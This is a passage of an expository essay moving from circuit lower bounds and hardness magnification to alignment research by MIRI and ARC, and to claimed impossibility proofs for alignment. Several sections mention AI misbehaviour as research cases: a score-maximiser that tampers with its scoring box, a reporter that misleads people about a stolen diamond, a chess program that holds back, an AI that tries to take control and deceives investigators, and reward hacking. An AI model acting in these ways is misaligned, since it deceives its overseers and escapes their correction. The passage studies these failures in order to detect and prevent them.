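Williams also showed that, for typical circuit classes, NEXP has a problem outside the class exactly when some polynomial-time test accepts at least one function and rejects every function with small circuits in the class. Any such lower bound therefore gives a constructive and useful property, so largeness is the condition a successful proof must give up.

In 2026 the method produced a lower bound from OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which had seemed unfavorable to lower bounds. The refutation also gave a fast way to count a puzzle's solutions. A general circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a puzzle with about s variables, and the counting takes 2 to the power of a constant times s/√(log s) steps. That is less than 2ⁿ as long as s is below a small multiple of n√(log n). Williams's argument then gives a problem that needs at least a constant times m√(log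 m) gates for infinitely many input lengths m. The problem is in E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time exponential in m with an oracle for NP.

For a million inputs, √(log m) is only about 4.5. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses a counting theorem by Claude to show that the bound loses only a factor of log log m if AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.

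### When a small bound would be enough

Hardness magnification, which Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam introduced in 2018, starts from lower bounds that seem almost provable. Proving that a certain restricted problem needs circuits of slightly more than linear size would imply that some NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

One such problem takes a truth table with N = 2ⁿ entries. The answer should be "yes" if some circuit with at most s gates computes the table exactly, and "no" if every circuit of that size gets at least 10% of the entries wrong. Either answer is acceptable for other tables. We can solve this problem with high probability by picking some entries at random and checking whether any circuit with at most s gates matches them all. With n = 20 and s = 100, there are fewer than 2¹⁷⁸² circuits, and each one that gets at least 10% of the table wrong matches k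 random entries with probability at most 0.9ᵏ, so checking 12,000 of the 1,048,576 entries is enough.

The shorter question is in NP because a matching circuit proves that the answer is yes. If every NP problem had polynomial-size circuits, a circuit with a number of gates polynomial in s could answer it. Repeating this about N times with different random entries and taking a majority vote makes errors so rare that one fixed choice of entries works for every table. The total number of gates is about N times a polynomial in s, which is below N^1.01 for large N when s is a fixed power of n. So a proof that the original problem needs N^1.01 gates would show that NP contains a problem without polynomial-size circuits, and hence that P ≠ NP.

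The argument works only for problems whose inputs we can compress in this way, and most problems lack this feature. *Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019) therefore argues that magnification can avoid the natural proofs barrier. Researchers also had good reason for hope because they could already prove bounds of about the required strength for closely related problems or against slightly weaker circuits.

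*Beyond Natural Proofs* also describes what stops them, the locality barrier. Most known lower bounds still hold if the circuit may also use a few oracle gates, each of which has few inputs and can compute any function of them. But the shortcut is itself a circuit of this kind. It repeatedly selects some entries and passes them to an oracle gate with few inputs, which answers the shorter question. So the restricted problem has small circuits with such gates, and a method can't prove the problem hard if its lower bounds still hold when these gates are allowed. A circuit lower bound that would lead to a breakthrough has to fail when the oracle gates are added, much as a proof that P ≠ NP has to fail with Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracle A.

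*Localizability of the approximation method* (2022) examined whether Razborov's method for monotone circuits might avoid this problem, and found that many of the bounds it gives also hold for circuits with these gates. Some lower bounds do not hold for such circuits, but none of those was both strong enough and of the right type for magnification.

### Two surprises in November 2026

For arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, results on restricted models gave little indication that a general lower bound was close. The test problem is the permanent, which is the determinant without minus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that arithmetic formulas for the n × n permanent need size of order n⁴/log n.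 Formulas are weaker than circuits because they cannot reuse intermediate results. Three months later, the two proofs that VP ≠ VNP gave a superpolynomial lower bound for circuits.

Computational Complexity gives Anthropic's bound as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for a constant c. With c = 1, this exceeds n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates. Aaronson thinks both proofs should avoid the natural proofs barrier because they end with diagonalization. He adds that neither used geometric complexity theory, a long programme by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni that sought lower bounds for the permanent through algebraic geometry.

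The first superlinear lower bound on general Boolean circuits for a problem in NP appeared the next day in OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The proof includes a bound, stated for networks of a special type, for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Williams noticed that the bound also covers ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a Lean proof of this extension. For 2ʷ words of 2w bits each, or n = 2ʷ × 2w bits in all, a circuit needs at least a constant times n(log n)^η gates, for some η > 0 that the proof does not identify.

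The bound improves on a record that had stayed linear since the 1970s. It can't be improved much further for this problem, because sorting the words puts equal ones next to each other, which gives circuits for distinctness with only a few more logarithmic factors. A superpolynomial bound needs a different problem and probably different ideas. Zamir calls the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and says that researchers do not yet understand how the model found the bound. As an illustration, he said that a 1% chance of settling P versus NP might now be 5%.

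### Learning algorithms and pseudorandom bits

The bounds for restricted circuits have not led to a proof that P ≠ NP, but several became useful for other purposes. Noam Nisan used the hardness of parity to make pseudorandom bits. His generator takes a short random string and outputs the parity of many groups of its bits, chosen so that the groups overlap very little. If a small constant-depth circuit could tell the output from coin flips, a slightly larger one could predict parity better than chance, which Håstad's work rules out. To produce N bits, the random string only needs to be as long as a power of log N. Anyone running a randomized constant-depth computation can therefore try every short string instead of flipping coins.

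Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Nisan used the switching lemma to learn unknown functions from examples. If a small constant-depth circuit computes a function, the function is close to a weighted combination of parities, each on only a few variables. A learner can estimate each parity's weight from random examples and so approximate the function well without seeing the circuit.

Razborov and Rudich had used the natural proofs argument to show which proofs were impossible. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova turned it into a learning method. Suppose we can query an unknown function that has small circuits of some type. From its values we can build many longer truth tables, as Nisan did with parity, and these also belong to functions with small circuits. A natural property distinguishes these tables from random ones, and a standard argument converts any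 such test into a circuit that predicts the unknown function. Combined with the bounds of Razborov and Smolensky, this method gave the first fairly fast learning algorithm for constant-depth circuits with MOD p gates, for prime p.

Constant-depth circuits have even helped in number theory. In 2009, Mark Braverman proved that small constant-depth circuits cannot distinguish truly random bits from bits that are random in every group of moderate size but not necessarily overall. According to Xie, OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the two-point Chowla conjecture uses this theorem. In its simplest case, the conjecture is that n and n + 1 agree about half the time on whether their number of prime factors, counting repeats, is even or odd. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 and 13 agree because both have an odd number of prime factors, but 13 and 14 = 2 × 7 disagree because 14 has an even number.

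## Alignment research that starts from restricted problems

Complexity theorists studied restricted circuits because general ones were too hard to analyse, and some alignment researchers have chosen restricted problems for the same reason. Two organisations did so with an explicit method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, looked for problems that nobody would know how to solve even with unlimited computing power. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looked for methods that its researchers could not imagine failing, and now works on explaining very small neural networks.

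### A computer the size of Jupiter

In 2015 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained how it chose research problems. MIRI looked for problems that researchers would be "unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", which is close to Conway's version of Pólya's advice. From these it kept the ones that mathematicians could already work on, that other AI researchers were unlikely to solve in the course of their own work, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI.

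Soares's example is a Jupiter-sized computer whose only goal is to fill the universe with diamond. Nobody knows how to program it, even though speed and memory are no obstacle and the goal is much simpler than anything people actually want.

He compares this with a task that brute force could solve. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program up to some length as a theory of how the box works, discard the theories that conflict with what it has seen, and choose the answers that the remaining theories predict will score highest, giving more weight to simpler theories. It only needs the score each theory predicts, so it never has to know what happens inside the theory. (If the box could break, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the scores.) Diamond does not come with a score,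 so the program would have to look inside each theory, find the carbon atoms and check their bonds, and still recognise diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

The essay *unbounded analysis* defends the method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, a search no real computer could finish. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, after researchers had developed several more ideas. Shannon was still far from a practical program, but he understood enough to start work on one, which Poe did not. The essay describes someone in Poe's position as "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work".

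Soares expected the results to be useful whatever form advanced AI took. He points out that probability theory helps with almost any program that has to handle uncertainty, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

Any practical solution would also run on a Jupiter-sized computer, so solving the practical problem would solve the unlimited version too. This alone doesn't show that solving the unlimited version first is a good route. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also proves the case n = 3, but proving that case first did little for the others. The history of chess and probability theory, however, suggests that starting with the easier problem is a good route.

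### An agent that trusts its successor

The essay also warns that a simplification may remove what makes a problem hard. For example, an AI with unlimited computing power that wants to build a successor with the same goals could simulate the successor exactly. But the AI would have to be larger than its successor, so simulating it doesn't show how an agent could trust one more capable than itself. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists reasoning about more capable agents among MIRI's open problems.

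In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version in which agents reason by formal proof. The title of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, refers to agents that approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent can prove that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe." But by Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S.

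Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". If we add "not S" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "not S" to T leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves S.

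If T proved the missing statement for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can approve its successor only by checking each of the successor's actions itself, in advance.

One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory, which adds to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the same stronger theory. If its theory were built by adding a hundred such axioms in turn, each covering the theory before it, the agent could start a chain of a hundred successors, each with a weaker theory than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more technical workarounds but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

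The obstacle depends on the restriction to proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) showed this for agents that choose each action by asking what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It proves that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming its separate choices are never badly coordinated.

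The following example shows how strong this assumption is. An agent chooses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of choosing red the other time, red is worth $3.50 on average and green $3. It therefore chooses red, though it would earn more by rewriting itself to choose green. Demski and colleagues, who give this example, call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then try more detailed ones. They describe their results as sketches that are a long way from practical use.

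### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory creates another problem for an agent that reasons about mathematics. In this theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a true mathematical statement. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, however little it has calculated. The theory therefore doesn't describe a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out the digit, so we can't use it to determine how much the evidence that interested Pólya should raise anyone's confidence in a conjecture.

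*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process proves theorems while traders buy and sell shares at each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

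This one condition has many consequences. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must converge. If each statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" were priced at 20 cents, a trader who sold one share of each would pay out $1 about one time in ten and gain 10 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

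The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one, with a budget for each, and then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with prices. For example, a trader that buys below 30 cents and sells above 30 cents must do nothing at exactly 30, so the algorithm can keep it from gaining by setting that price.

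Earlier work on reasoning about unproved statements had listed many desirable properties. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to satisfy only two of them, computability and being hard to exploit, and report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that ten others follow. One is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. Löb's theorem prevents a theory from trusting its own proofs in the corresponding way.

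This work relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power, because its algorithm would run on an ordinary computer, given enough time. But the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't choose which questions to work on, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

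### What MIRI concluded

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's 2015 post, objected that unlimited computing power could make a problem harder to think about. He said a program that traces every possible future in full detail has to define a goal over an enormous tree of possibilities, while a child learns its values along with a small model of the world. He also argued that modern machine learning, like computer graphics, consists of approximations that people judge by experiment, and that researchers could also test safety by experiment, using populations of childlike AIs.

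Soares replied that a program can always leave extra computing power unused. He also denied that approximate problems are beyond theory. His example was the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on a mass of special rules until Judea Pearl and others found a theory of probabilistic networks that replaced many of them. Cannell answered that those networks had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that it was neural networks that finally displaced expert systems. Another commenter suggested that assuming limitless computing power might direct attention to the wrong questions.

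Cannell's prediction about the form AI would take has held up better. The systems of 2026 came from training large neural networks, and neither logical induction nor the work on tiling has an established use in aligning them. The missing theory may still be necessary.

MIRI gave up on the programme in stages. In 2018 it said it had moved much of its effort to new research, most of which it would keep private, and in 2020 it said this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares had written in 2022 that he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. He still thought a few people in MIRI's circle were working on real parts of it, but expected such research to need about a century at the previous decade's pace. He also still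 thought nobody knew how to build the diamond machine.

### A builder and a breaker

ARC's first large project, a December 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, started from another diamond problem, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose forecast looks good. But a thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast would still look good, but because the predictor had to model what the thief does, it would in some sense contain the fact that the diamond was gone. The task is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and truthfully answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The report calls this eliciting latent knowledge.

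One researcher, the builder, proposes a way to train the reporter. Another, the breaker, describes a world in which that training produces a reporter that misleads people. The breaker only has to show that this world is possible, not that it is likely. The builder then changes the proposal, and the breaker tries again.

The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The breaker points out that two different reporters would get all of these cases right. One translates what the predictor knows. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and is wrong exactly when the video misleads people. The builder might then penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translation is simpler than imitating a person. But the breaker can imagine a predictor that understands the vault in terms unlike ours. The translation gets longer as the predictor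 becomes larger and stranger, while the model of a person stays the same size, so at some point the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

The research is restricted to one question about one kind of AI, but proposals are tested more strictly than usual. Christiano expected that a proposal with no remaining counterexample would also work on AI systems far more capable than today's, and researchers could look for such a proposal without waiting for those systems. Finding a counterexample on paper usually takes hours or days, whereas an experiment on a present-day model might never include the case that matters. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem.

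A counterexample in this game is an obstruction, like the quadratic sets that showed Roth's method fails for four-term progressions. It refutes one proposal and shows what the next has to handle. But it is less exact, because the breaker describes a possible AI instead of constructing one.

### Soares's objection to most plans

Soares's 2022 essay reviewed the plans of about a dozen researchers and groups and argued that most of them avoid the hard part. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work far outside its training and its alignment does not keep up. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but their brains also let them achieve new goals of their own, including birth control.

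He made two objections to eliciting latent knowledge. The first is that after the turn, an AI's new abilities may not come from the training process that people control, just as most human technology comes from culture and not from genes, so correcting the AI through training may no longer work. The second is that its concepts may become unreadable. Someone who had scanned mammal brains throughout evolution might understand vision very well and still be lost when one species began to think about abstract mathematics. A reporter that could keep up would have to be about as capable as the AI it reports on, and people would then have to make sure the reporter stayed honest.

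By his count, at least nine of the approaches assumed the central problem away or hoped to get around it. He thought the problem was "normally hard" and blamed the poor prospects on how few people were working on it. He admitted that he wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers and had probably misunderstood some of them.

Christiano replied in the comments that ARC tries to write down specific ways in which an AI's abilities could grow beyond its training, such as reasoning in longer chains, learning by trial and error once in use, or searching internally for better strategies. For each, ARC asks whether a proposed alignment method would carry over and adds any gap to a list of problems. He saw real difficulties in several cases but none that changed the nature of the problem. He thought Soares's sense of where the hard part lies had not yet had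 much contact with "either reality or with formal reasoning", and that a useful objection would explain why particular methods fail.

Soares and Christiano disagree about which restricted problem contains the difficulty. Soares thinks present-day systems are like two-dimensional fluids, where a proof can succeed because the dangerous effect, vortex stretching, is absent. Vortex stretching is a known mechanism that anyone can calculate with. Soares could point to an analogy with evolution, but not to a mechanism of that kind. Christiano's demand for a concrete case is reasonable, but it favours problems that people can already describe.

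### Estimates instead of proofs

By 2022 ARC had concluded that it needed a better idea of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A formal proof that a large network will behave well seems hopeless, and test runs show only what happened on the tests. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed something in between, called a heuristic argument. A researcher estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and revises the estimate when somebody finds one.

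Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, shows how this works. There are about N² pairs (a, b) of whole numbers of size about N, and the nth powers near Nⁿ are about Nⁿ⁻¹ apart, ignoring constants. If aⁿ + bⁿ were no more likely to be an nth power than other numbers of its size, the chance would be about 1/Nⁿ⁻¹, and there would be about N³⁻ⁿ solutions. This correctly predicts many solutions for n = 2, where the estimate is N, and few or none for n = 4, where it is 1/N. For n = 3 it predicts about one solution at every scale, and so infinitely many, but there are none. The structure of a³ + b³ that Euler used justifies revising that estimate.

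ARC wanted to make such reasoning precise enough for a computer to carry out on a neural network. In the vault example, a heuristic argument might explain that the forecasts usually show a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera records it. When a photograph covers the lens, the forecast looks the same, but that explanation no longer applies. A computer could flag the case without anyone having to translate the predictor's internal representations into human terms.

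### Ten parameters and 432

ARC then tried the idea on the small networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, which appeared in January 2026. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second largest.

The smallest handles a list of two, so it must find the smaller number. It has two neurons, both starting at 0. ARC's researchers designed a perfect version by hand. Write [z] for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When the network reads x, it updates its neurons p and q to

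new p = [x − p + q], new q = [p − q − x].

After the network has processed 0.7 and −0.4, p is 0 and q is 1.1. The score is p − q for the first position and q − p for the second, here −1.1 and 1.1, so the network correctly chooses the second. In general, the score for the second position is the first number minus the second, so it is positive exactly when the second number is smaller.

The trained network has 10 parameters with the same pattern of signs but slightly different sizes. It divides the inputs into six regions, and in each region its decision depends on a weighted difference of the two numbers. In two regions the weights have to be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only when the two numbers are so close that this discrepancy changes the decision, which happens for about one input in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000. Measuring this error rate by running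 the network would take tens of thousands of tests, but ARC calculated it with a few operations.

ARC's test for an explanation is whether it lets someone estimate the network's accuracy from the parameters alone, at least as precisely as test runs that use the same amount of computing. ARC's stricter test counts the coincidences that an explanation takes as given. For the 10-parameter network, these amount to about 40 bits, 22 of them from the two near-equalities. Training probably had to supply about that much information, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

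Checking regions one by one quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with length. For a 32-parameter network trained on lists of three numbers, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. This approach roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks that it more or less understands the network.

ARC is stuck on the network for ten numbers, which has 16 neurons and 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the neurons do. One of them holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and others leave out a different number. These values help find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives the maxima 9, 7 and 9. The 7 is the second-largest number, and it appears when the largest is left out, so it also shows where the largest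 is. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. It also could not use what it knew to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

Each network needed its own analysis, as did the exponents 3, 5 and 7 in Fermat's Last Theorem, and the work grew quickly. ARC describes these analyses as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically. Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as a surprisingly difficult target, even for networks of this size, in the 31 August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

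### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has had more success with much larger networks whose parameters are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a network with many neurons in each layer. They track the distribution of values from layer to layer instead of running the network.

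If a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random trials would typically be off by about 0.006. In a real network the neurons are correlated and the distributions are not quite bell curves, so Wu and colleagues also track quantities called cumulants. They start with the averages, then add correlations between pairs, then corrections that involve three or more neurons. They conjecture that, apart from constants, each further order divides the squared error by the ratio of the network's width to its depth. For a network 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, that ratio is 64.

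They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the usual kind, which replaces negative values with 0. On networks of that size, the method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which matter most for safety because a thousand ordinary tests would usually miss a failure that happens once in a million runs.

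A random network is an easy case, as a random set was for Roth, because independence is nearly the right assumption. Training creates structure that makes this assumption fail, and the 432-parameter network shows that the structure can be complicated even in a small network. Wu and colleagues have taken a small step towards handling training by using their estimates to train one network to copy a random network.

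Christiano (2026) explains in *Returning to ARC* why he came back to lead the organisation. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and wants an alternative ready. ARC's plan relies on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Gowers has called the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so the kind of search that trains a network could also explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and if ARC is going to fail, he sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

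Readers questioned what use such an explanation would be, since nobody could read it. One asked about a program that plays chess. ARC replied that the explanation would never contain a statement such as "the program is not trying", but it would give a lower estimate of the chance of winning in games where the program holds back, without anyone having to play them. Similarly, someone could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong, and that estimate should jump when an AI begins an attempt to take control. ARC conceded that this fails if the AI could also deceive the investigators, a case that needs further work. Another reader objected that alignment depends on people's intentions and circumstances, so no account of a network's computation can settle which of its features matter.

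The work is still restricted to tiny or random networks. In the same discussion, ARC wrote that it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo collection would be "a huge milestone".

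## Impossibility results about alignment compared with barrier theorems

ARC has not yet explained its 432-parameter network, but that doesn't show that nobody can. Other researchers have published proofs that some part of alignment is impossible or would take too many resources, and they often call these results barriers. In complexity theory, a barrier rules out only one kind of argument and leaves the question open. To compare the two, we can ask whether an alignment result rules out a family of methods or the goal itself, whether it applies to all possible programs or to the systems people build, which assumption the proof depends on, and what restriction would avoid the result.

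### A checker for every program

The simplest argument uses Henry Rice's 1953 theorem about what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) derives a similar result from the halting problem.

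Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever gives an unsafe output. For any program P, we can build a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P, and gives an unsafe output if P stops. Q is unsafe exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

This rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but not safe programs or proofs that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that answers every request with "I can't help" is safe, and this is easy to prove. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having at most 100 states, but sets these aside because safety is about behaviour. However, a property of the code can guarantee a behaviour. A program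 that has no instruction for deleting files, and no way to run other code, never deletes a file. Testing for such instructions doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the test also rejects some harmless programs, including any whose delete instruction never runs.

The proof also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and writes an answer of limited length, always stops. In principle we could check its answer to every input, but there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. An agent that runs indefinitely and keeps unlimited notes is closer to Rice's setting, but limiting its running time would guarantee that it stops. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended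 use, but accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

### Proving that a policy never fails

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) addresses computational difficulty and claims five independent proofs that machine learning cannot produce safe, highly capable AI. The paper studies policies, which are rules that give an output for every input. Its soundest theorem is that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and here that proof is one unsafe input.

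Checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. For any logical formula with m variables, we can define a policy that acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is as hard as any problem in coNP. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can check every policy.

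Yao extends the conclusion to policies that may fail very rarely and places a failure rate of one in a billion in the intractable region, but the proof does not support this. A formula with m input bits that is sometimes false may be false on only one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the argument works only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. For 100 input bits, 2⁻ᵐ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer can then try every input, since there are at most 537 million. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, as long as the tests resemble real use.

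Yao answers such objections by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals will look for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail, so an average failure rate means little. This is a serious reason to demand perfect safety, and the theorem applies if we do. But the theorem covers all policies, including those that encode arbitrary formulas. A restricted family of policies may be easy to check, just as 2SAT is easy although 3SAT is hard. Yao's own first suggestion is to limit what AI systems can do so that people can still verify them.

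Another of the theorems is false as stated. According to it, the robustly safe neural networks of a common type have measure zero, so a random choice of parameters has no chance of producing one. A counterexample is a single neuron that outputs [wx + b] for inputs x between 0 and 1, where only outputs above 1 are catastrophic. If w and b both lie between −1/4 and 1/4, the output never exceeds 1/2. These settings fill a square of area 1/4, so they do not have measure zero. Yao's proof assumes that a tiny change in the parameters can make any safe network unsafe, which is true only of networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies met a safety threshold.

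Yao also uses diagonalization to argue that for any list of alignment techniques, meaning algorithms that turn one policy into another, some policy defeats them all. A technique that turns every policy into one that always answers "I can't help" is a counterexample. In the proof that EXP is larger than P, the program D only had to differ from every program on the list. That is not enough here, because a policy that does the opposite of its repaired version doesn't make the repaired version unsafe.

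### The price of agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) and a later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), model alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives, such as how harmful or how honest an action is. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and partial knowledge, send one another messages, and update their beliefs rationally. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi gives the agents unlimited computing power and perfect communication, so that any difficulty in this model should also affect real systems.

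The main theorem is that in the worst case they must exchange at least a constant times M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The logarithm appears even with one person, one AI and one objective. Suppose the person knows the score and the AI has no idea what it is. After receiving b bits, the AI can have at most 2ᵇ different estimates, each within ε of the scores in a band of width 2ε. The bands must cover at least 1 − δ of the scale, so b is at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the AI needs at least 45 bands, which takes about 5.5 bits.

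Ten objectives then require 55 bits, and a million require about 700 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this follows only if the number of objectives is astronomical. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ states, and encoding a separate, unrelated objective for each would be infeasible. Nobody has shown that human values require so many separate objectives. The factor N² is also less secure than the rest, because the proof adds up the communication for each pair of agents, although agents in the model broadcast their messages, so one message can inform everybody.

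The theorem limits how efficiently the agents can reach agreement, but agreement is still possible, and Nayebi gives an algorithm that always reaches it. Nayebi calculates that even two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose tolerances could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need far fewer. Agreement is also not quite alignment, since an AI can know exactly what people want and do something else.

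Two further results rule out families of methods. The first covers agents whose beliefs shift only gradually with each message, and who start by reconciling their different initial beliefs through a specified procedure. The communication they need can also grow in proportion to D. The second covers agents that learn by random sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by only one part in a million, they may need on the order of a million samples before they can begin. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people intended, is "globally inevitable" in large settings. The sampling result shows that samplers will miss some rare cases, but not that an AI will exploit them.

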